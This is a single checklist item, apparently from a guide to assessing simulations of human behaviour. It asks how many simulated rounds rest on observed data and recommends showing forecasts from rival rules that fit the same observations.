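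10. How many rounds does the simulation cover, and for how many has anyone observed real people? A forecast for round 200 that rests on eight observed rounds should come with the forecasts of at least one rival rule that fits those eight equally well.
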